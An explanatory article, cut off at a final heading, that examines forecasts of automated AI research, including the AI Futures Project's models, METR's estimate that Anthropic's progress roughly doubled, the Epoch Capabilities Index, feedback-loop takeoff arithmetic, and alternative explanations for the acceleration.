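*f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))*

Here *S* is the efficiency of algorithms, *S′* is the rate at which it improves, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and compute, and *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in METR's horizon formula, *E* is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and *v* sets how fast automation rises from there. Better algorithms raise *f*, which concentrates human work on fewer tasks and makes algorithms improve faster.

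Kwa's range for *v* means that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At his starting growth rates, fivefold a year for algorithms and 2.6-fold for compute, that increase would take between seven and 20 months. The date depends mostly on *v* and *β*, and falls after 2036 only if automation is slow and improvements also get harder quickly. Kwa could not backtest the model, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. The model's dates fall in the early 2030s without any superexponential curve, which is some evidence that such dates do not depend on that assumption.

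### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's larger task suite and the horizons of the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5 months.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. The change rests on judgment, and it shows a weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, since impressive new models can move the forecaster's threshold as well as the trend line. The other reasons were the commercial success of coding agents and that some researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated research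 even sooner than the group did.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, gave January 2029. The August forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Their ranges are wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

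### Extrapolating uplift

The August update added two methods that do not need a time horizon. The group's favourite method was coding uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the threshold for the Automated Coder was 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. On those estimates, the Automated Coder was 4.25 doublings away and would arrive in May 2028.

Uplift has a big advantage over the time horizon because its threshold is far less uncertain. The speedup from an Automated Coder must be large but cannot plausibly be in the thousands. Kokotajlo's uplift threshold of 20 and the full model's 32 differ by 0.7 doublings, while Jurkovic's and Lifland's horizon thresholds in 2025 differed by 6.4.

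The uncertainty is now in the present value, which people can at least try to measure. Lifland and colleagues discuss several estimates of it. The table shows the result for each, with the other two numbers unchanged.

| Uplift now | Where the estimate comes from | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 24 |
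| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of that range | 44 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their speedup. The true value is probably between the two, but that range still covers more than two and a half years.

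The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Part of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model far above Anthropic's usual trend on general capability. To adjust for this, the group used the later date when Anthropic would have reached Mythos Preview's capability on its usual trend, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

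A constant bias in the surveys, such as staff always reporting three times the true gain, would cancel out of the doubling time. But two surveys are very little to extrapolate from, and the staff may have become more enthusiastic between them.

Assuming exponential growth is also a simplification. In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve that would level off above 100%, so AI can eventually do every task. Uplift grows roughly exponentially while many tasks remain, then accelerates as AI becomes able to do the last ones. The full model can therefore give earlier dates than the simple calculation, as it did for Kokotajlo.

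### Extrapolating revenue

The December 2025 post had already made a crude revenue forecast. The leading AI company earned about $20 billion a year, and revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

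The August method ties revenue to capability. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index was rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they expected a company to have when it first built an Automated Coder. They assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year because they expected Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow soon.

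Revenue is easy to measure and shows that customers find the models useful. But it also depends on prices, competition and how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, none of which measures coding ability. Nobody knows what revenue corresponds to automated coding. If two forecasters' estimates of that revenue differ by a factor of ten, their dates differ by 14 to 17 months at the assumed growth rates.

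### How independent are the three methods?

Kokotajlo got similar dates for the Automated Coder from time horizon, uplift and revenue, and Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. But the three methods have a lot in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

All three methods feed into the AI Futures Model, where they mainly determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The model's assumptions about chip supply, hiring, diminishing returns and the feedback from automated research are the same whichever method the forecaster uses, so an error in any of them shifts all three dates together.

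This happened with the group's 2025 models. Lifland's two medians were close, at 2027 and 2028. A single change to how both models handled diminishing returns then pushed one back by 13 months and the other by eight.

The three methods also rely on overlapping evidence. The estimate of uplift growth comes from Anthropic's staff, Anthropic's revenue was a main guide to revenue growth, and its models set several of the recent records for time horizons. The correction for Mythos Preview and the revenue method both use a capability index. The same people also chose the uncertain parameters for all three methods. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift numbers. They conceded that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

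Each method adds some information the others lack. A company's revenue could stall while its engineers kept getting faster, and METR's task suite ran out of hard tasks in spring 2026 while the other two numbers could still be measured. But the methods' agreement mainly shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another. It would be stronger evidence if different people who didn't know the group's dates had chosen the thresholds.

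### Grading AI 2027

The scenario made many numerical predictions for 2025 and 2026, and the authors have compared them with what happened. For each quantity they calculated a pace, which is 1 if progress matched the scenario and 0.5 if it was half as fast. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 0.65.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
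| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The headline number depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which the authors considered a worse indicator.

The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction one takes as the original. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder on the scenario's schedule, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that the team had published and titotal criticised.

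AI 2027 ends its takeoff in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the 32 months become 49, which moves superintelligence to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had also changed which predictions it counted. It dropped old ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the compute figures for late 2025. The net effect of these omissions is unclear, because the benchmark scores included SWE-bench, one of the slowest results, while compute had mostly been on pace. The group also left out the compute budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of data.

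They kept the prediction they had got most wrong, which was how prominent AI would be to the public. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. Kokotajlo later thought they should perhaps have excluded it when estimating dates, since public attention does not make AI improve faster. Excluding it would have raised the estimated pace.

The speedup that AI gives to research on algorithms is the measure closest to the main claim of *AI 2027*, and the hardest to grade because no public statistic records it. The scenario puts the speedup at a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. To check this, the authors compared their old estimates with their new ones. They had since lowered their estimate for early 2025, and in February they estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the start of that year.

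The percentage excludes qualitative predictions. The authors judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace, and they thought the scenario's account of early 2026, which centres on coding automation, held up very well. They saw no sign of its mid-2026 prediction that the Chinese government would consolidate its AI companies and give computing power a high priority.

The grade so far covers the part of the scenario in which existing trends continue. It cannot yet test the intelligence explosion, which the scenario places in 2027, or the assumption that automated coding leads to it within a year. Kokotajlo nevertheless used the pace as a fourth method for dating the Automated Coder. A pace of 75% gave mid-2027 and a pace of 60% gave early 2028, both close to his other results. That agreement adds little evidence, because the pace is partly an average over time horizons, uplift and revenue.

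## A combined index: the Epoch Capabilities Index and the claim that AI is speeding up its own research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its dates again, mainly because METR had studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. To compare one year's progress with another's, METR needed a metric that covers both years, and most tests saturate too quickly for that. It used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale.

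### How the index works

Epoch AI gets round saturation by fitting a statistical model to the scores of about 200 AI models on about 40 benchmarks. Each AI model has an ability, *C*, much like a chess player's rating. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise as models get more able:

*score = σ(a × (C − D))*

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's horizon formula. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50% and one at 160 scores 88%. Epoch AI chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the recorded scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if enough other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

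Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Zero has no special meaning, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. The scores also have error ranges. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), so Epoch AI's data don't show which is better.

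Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, 2.3 times the rate of 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the history by date instead and found a 1.9-fold speedup, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to the early data on four metrics, checks how well each predicts the next six months, then adds a data point and repeats the test. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. A single straight line predicted best for the fourth metric, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI has only about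 a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three metrics that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so Epoch AI thinks the speedup may not extend to other kinds of work.

### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

"Progress has doubled" has a definite meaning only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Tests of people have the same problem. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it wouldn't make sense to call that pupil 50% better.

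The shape of the ECI's S-curve determines what counts as an equal step in ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and going from 50% to 88% as two. Another S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but it would change the distances between them, which are used to calculate growth rates.

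Other metrics space the same models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 scored five points above Opus 4.5 on the ECI, a gain the frontier makes about every four months. Its time horizon was 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. If minutes were the right scale, the progress between these two models, released ten weeks apart, would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon avoids this absurd result and makes the chart look much like the ECI chart, but there is no evidence that the logarithm in particular is the true scale of capability.

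Test makers can also unintentionally distort the trend, because they write benchmarks with current models in mind. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and more of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at those, so part of the 2024 acceleration may come from the tests. METR's time horizon may have the same flaw. Its suite combines very short tasks with a set of longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, and the horizon trend bends at about the point where the two sets meet. If so, the bend in one metric does not confirm the bend in the other.

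This objection is weaker for an acceleration that began in late 2025, since it would require the mix of tests to have changed again around then. But the size of the speedup still depends on how much progress a point represents at different levels of the index. If a point near 165 represents three quarters of the progress that a point near 140 does, a 1.9-fold speedup would really be 1.4-fold. The link that the AI Futures Project found between the index and revenue is a partial check, but relying on it requires arguing that each tenfold rise in revenue is an equal gain.

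### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses a ratio of this kind as a warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

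That is a high bar. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the AI Futures Project also uses, suggests that the pace of research is roughly

*(labour uplift)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45*

Kwa (2026) points out that doubling the pace through labour alone then takes a labour uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. He thinks this would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Compute can also keep growing without counting towards the threshold. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would be about 5.1 times as fast (2 × 8^0.45) by the time Anthropic reached the threshold.

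During 2026 Anthropic's statements moved closer to that limit. In April it wrote that AI's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind it. Anthropic's public risk report in August described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used the private report's figures to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

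In early November Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What METR measured

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how METR reached the findings it published on November 5. Between August and October, a small METR team interviewed about 15 people and examined Anthropic's employee surveys and its data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

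The main public evidence is a chart of AECI. After October 2025 the trend line rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, put the ratio at about 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the rise to the addition of recent internal models. He accepts that the results for public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

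The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other developers lowered it to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup at the time of the study, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

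Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain how to combine them. The analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for the 80% are also missing.

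METR had some independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the full version, concluded that Anthropic had now crossed it.

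### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra then worked backwards to what a doubled pace requires of researchers. Her argument has three steps, each of which raises the number.

On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If that sum doubles and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra. The factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up is

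*x = 2 + g_c / g_a*

where *g_c* is the growth rate of compute and *g_a* the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If the two were equal, *x* is 3. If algorithms were already growing twice as fast as compute, it is 2.5. Cotra's range was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra also assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of each. AI raises labour but not the supply of chips, so speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of *x* requires a labour uplift of *x* squared. A speedup of 2 to 3 therefore requires an uplift of 4 to 9. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the required uplift is 3.5 to 7.4.

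Diminishing returns raise the figure, because researchers who find improvements faster also use up the easy ones faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips was enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Staff and chips are still growing at about the old rate, but the difficulty is now increasing faster, so AI has to make up the difference.

Cotra gives no formula for this step, but an example shows its size. Suppose total research input has to double every year to sustain the old pace. After three months at 2.5 times that pace, researchers have made seven and a half months of progress, while staff and chips have grown for only three. Keeping up the faster pace then takes 2^(4.5/12) ≈ 1.3 times the research input that this growth provides at a constant uplift. Because research input scales with the square root of labour, the uplift has to grow by 1.3 squared, or about 1.7, from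 6.25 to about 10.5. After six months at the faster pace, it would have to be about 18.

Cotra's own estimate of the uplift is about 10, which she calls very uncertain. She compares it to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. A team ten times as large would achieve less, because people have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, close to her estimate. But the reports are informal, and developers in an earlier METR experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

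### An estimate from lines of code

In July, Kwa had estimated the same uplift from the amount of code merged. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and coding and other work combine according to the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard one in economics, then the uplift is the square root of the increase in code, √8 ≈ 2.8.

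Kwa's estimate of the uplift barely depends on how easily coding can replace other research work, ranging only from about 2.75 to 3.1. If coding is a poor substitute for that work, it must have become at least 23 times as fast to yield eight times the code, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, and each hour of coding has become only about four times as productive.

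The value of the code matters far more. In an earlier METR experiment, developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If that applied at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate would drop to around 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa thought an uplift of about 2.5 was reasonable but noted that others at METR disagreed.

The table applies his method to each quarter. It takes the square root of Anthropic's code output and applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to get the speedup in algorithmic research. It then treats algorithms as half of all progress, as Cotra's higher figure does. The calculation ignores diminishing returns.

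| Quarter | Code per person | Labour uplift | Speedup in algorithms | Speedup in overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| April to June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for uplift minus 1, labour uplift rises from 2.8 in mid-May to about 4.7 in October, algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast, and overall progress is 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the AI-caused part of METR's estimate, but with half the labour uplift Cotra thought necessary. Most of the difference comes from her allowance for diminishing returns.

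The overall speedup of 1.1 in the first row, for late 2025, is far too small to explain a trend that had supposedly doubled its pace since October. Either AI helped with much more than code, or something else started the acceleration.

### The feedback argument

Cotra's article applies the usual argument for a fast takeoff to METR's result. The argument is that AI speeds up the research that improves AI. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

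One simple way to write this down is to let *p* be the pace of progress relative to the old pace, and to assume that each unit of progress multiplies *p* by the same factor. Then

*1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − k × t*

where *p₀* is today's pace and *k* measures the strength of the feedback. The reciprocal of the pace falls in a straight line, and when it reaches zero the pace is infinite. Lifland and colleagues use an AI-caused pace of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. The reciprocals are 0.83 and 0.59, so the line reaches zero 14 months after November, in January 2028. If AI caused all of a doubled pace, the November reciprocal is 0.5 and the line reaches zero in nine months.

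No research programme can go infinitely fast, so the formula stops being usable at that date. The same two data points are also consistent with much slower progress.

| Change in pace after November 2026 | Pace in November 2027 | Progress in those 12 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Rises by 42% every six months | 3.4 | 2.5 |
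| Rises by a fixed factor for each unit of progress | 10 | 3.7 |

Even the fastest case yields less than four years of progress at the old pace by November 2027. A forecaster who concludes that superintelligence will arrive then must believe it was only about four years away without any speedup from AI. Most earlier panel forecasts would have put it much further off, though the AI Futures Project might well have accepted the four-year figure. Most of the formula's speedup comes in the last few months, where it is least believable.

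Progress compounds only if labour uplift rises fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. At 2.5 times the old pace, researchers cover a year's worth of algorithmic progress in 4.8 months. If each such year of progress doubles the research input needed for the next, and staff and chips grow only at the old rate, labour uplift has to rise 2.3-fold every 4.8 months to keep the pace constant. The reported uplift at Anthropic went from 4 in March to about 12 in the autumn, or roughly 2.1-fold per 4.8 months, so the pace would hold roughly steady. If each year of progress makes the next only 1.5 times as hard, a 1.6-fold rise is enough to keep the pace constant, and the reported growth in uplift would increase it.

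Nobody outside the companies has measured that difficulty with nearly enough precision, and self-reports are a poor guide to uplift. So two people can accept everything in METR's report and still disagree about whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Compute for experiments also gets scarcer relative to labour as AI supplies more of the labour. If the exponent on labour is one half, a hundredfold labour uplift speeds up algorithmic progress only tenfold. If fast researchers run out of useful things to do between experiments, the exponent will fall and the gain will be even smaller.

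### The AI Futures Project's update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate an AI-caused speedup of 1.7 (80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives 1.72). They estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The new forecast was for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder, because research also requires choosing what to try. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. All the update's contributors now thought it would probably come in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would follow before 2028.

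| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive a takeoff | some time in 2027 |
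| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods that extend a trend mostly leave out further help from AI, so their contributors think the resulting dates may be too late. The estimate based on staff reports could be too early if staff exaggerate. Five of the six methods still give dates in 2027, but most of them use Anthropic's data on its own progress or METR's reading of it. An error in the 1.7 figure would affect several dates at once, as errors in shared inputs did in the group's earlier models.

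For the last row, the group ran its August model many times with different parameter values and threw out every run that did not reach a speedup of 1.7 by November. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of runs met this condition. The remaining runs had unusually fast automation. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a middling human researcher in September 2026, so it reached superhuman taste within months. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the runs then had to speed up less abruptly.

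Filtering in this way is reasonable if the speedup is certain and the model is right apart from its parameters, but neither condition is well established. To raise a probability from 4% to 50%, the evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speedup is real as if it were smaller. METR's range of 1.3 to 3, combined with a tentative guess about causes, may not be that strong by itself. The redacted evidence might be strong enough. METR's researchers saw it, but the AI Futures Project had to take their word for it.

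The August model may instead have given 1.7 too low a probability. Greenblatt had also expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, but Mowshowitz found METR's result unsurprising and noted that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Opus 5.5. If the model left out something important, its surviving runs reached 1.7 for the wrong reason, and their later course is weak evidence about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake, including in the model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions. Their February date is therefore weaker evidence than the simple extrapolations, which do not rely on the part of the model that had just failed.

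### Other explanations

In a comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. The industry's frontier sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI, whose models then led the index, introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's own progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gains from reasoning training, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. On this view, Anthropic sped up later because it learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

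Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table gives the average rise in each company's best score from early 2024 to autumn 2025, and from autumn 2025 to mid-2026.

| Company | Early 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to its latest record | Autumn 2025 to late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 points a year | 22.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI | 15.2 points a year | 21.1 | 14.4 |

The last two columns differ because, by late July, neither company had beaten its own record for some weeks. Depending on the column, Anthropic sped up 1.7-fold or 1.5-fold, and OpenAI sped up 1.4-fold or not at all. An error of three points in a single score changes a rate over half a year by about six points a year, so the OpenAI figures are compatible with either a speedup or none. Still, nostalgebraist's account predicts this pattern of a clear speedup at Anthropic and a doubtful one at OpenAI. It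 also explains why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when other developers were included, since OpenAI's fast growth was already in the baseline.

METR's report is compatible with some of this. Its 80% figure applied to the acceleration in autumn 2026, and METR considered other factors more important a year earlier. Kwa's code figures are consistent with that timing. Late gains from reasoning training could have raised the slope in 2025, and AI assistance could have sustained it as those gains ran out. For that to be true, the contribution from AI assistance must have grown about as fast as the gains from reasoning training faded, which is possible but would be a bit of a coincidence.

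A larger model could also have caused a one-off jump. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's frontier was rising by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it. The jump alone could raise a year's gain from 13.6 to 19.4 points, making progress look 1.4 times as fast with no change in the underlying rate.

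dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test this. A jump with no change of slope fits badly, because the models after Mythos Preview also improved quickly. A jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits well, and so does a slope 1.69 times as steep that starts ten weeks after Mythos Preview, to allow researchers time to learn to use it. A simple subtraction agrees. Taking the 5.8-point jump out of a 29-point year leaves 23 points, or 1.7 times the old rate. Part of what METR reported as a doubling may therefore be a jump, with a smaller lasting acceleration underneath.

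The slope also depends on which models are included. A line through the Opus models alone rises by about 35 points a year after the break, faster than the Mythos line at 27 to 29. The two lines would soon cross, so the faster Opus growth cannot last if Mythos is the larger model. dprkay suggests that the smaller Opus models were catching up because Anthropic was training them on Mythos's outputs. Growth of that kind stops once the gap has closed.

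Hiring may explain some of the rest. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it, one as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. dprkay guesses that the number of people doing this research is growing by 1.5 to 2 times a year. Growth at a steady rate would already be part of the old trend, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if it sped up as well or brought in unusually good people.

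### What would tell them apart

The explanations make different predictions for the next year.

| Explanation | Anthropic's AECI | Other leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance that compounds | Rises by more than 29 points a year and keeps speeding up | Speed up too, once their researchers have models as good |
| Late gains from reasoning training | Stays near 29 points a year, then slows as spending on this training levels off | No second break at OpenAI |
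| A jump from a larger model | Falls back to about 23 points a year or less | Jump when they train larger models |

Epoch AI's simulations suggest that the index can reveal a twofold speedup within two or three months. Smaller speedups take longer to detect. After six months, the gap between a pace of 40 points a year and one of 29 is only five or six points, and the error range on a single model's score is about three points either way. The index also needs new, harder benchmarks throughout that time, and a change in the tests could itself alter the trend.

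The AECI line can't show how much of a rise in scores came from AI assistance and how much from better training methods that people devised. Separating the two takes data on how the improvements came about. A company could give its newest model to some research teams a few months before others and compare how many algorithmic gains each group finds with the same compute. It could also record when each gain was discovered. dprkay expects better research assistance to take three to six months to improve pretraining, and less time to improve later training, so gains that come sooner than that after the model is introduced need another explanation.

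Anthropic probably has much of the relevant data already. It showed METR figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, along with its own analyses of the speedup from AI and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the company for this material. Releasing the compute figures alone would show whether the jump to Mythos Preview was as large as expected from its extra compute.

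## Checks against real work inside companies and in experiments

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled applied to well-specified tasks, and much of a researcher's work is not well specified. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often AI agents finish the work given to them by the companies' own staff. Experimenters have also timed programmers with and without AI, asked software maintainers whether they would accept AI-written code, and had experienced workers from most parts of the US economy grade AI's answers.

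### Success rates inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents had succeeded. It left out tasks with unclear outcomes and grouped the rest by how long a person would need to do them. A November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, revised the method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

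| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that better models may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The success rate will go up if researchers learn what agents are good at, and down if they give them harder tasks.

The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

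Success without help is a strict standard. According to the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents and people working together succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks, twice the rate for agents alone.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also suggests limited autonomy. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved.

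Anthropic uses a looser standard, counting Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures.

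### Naam's comparison

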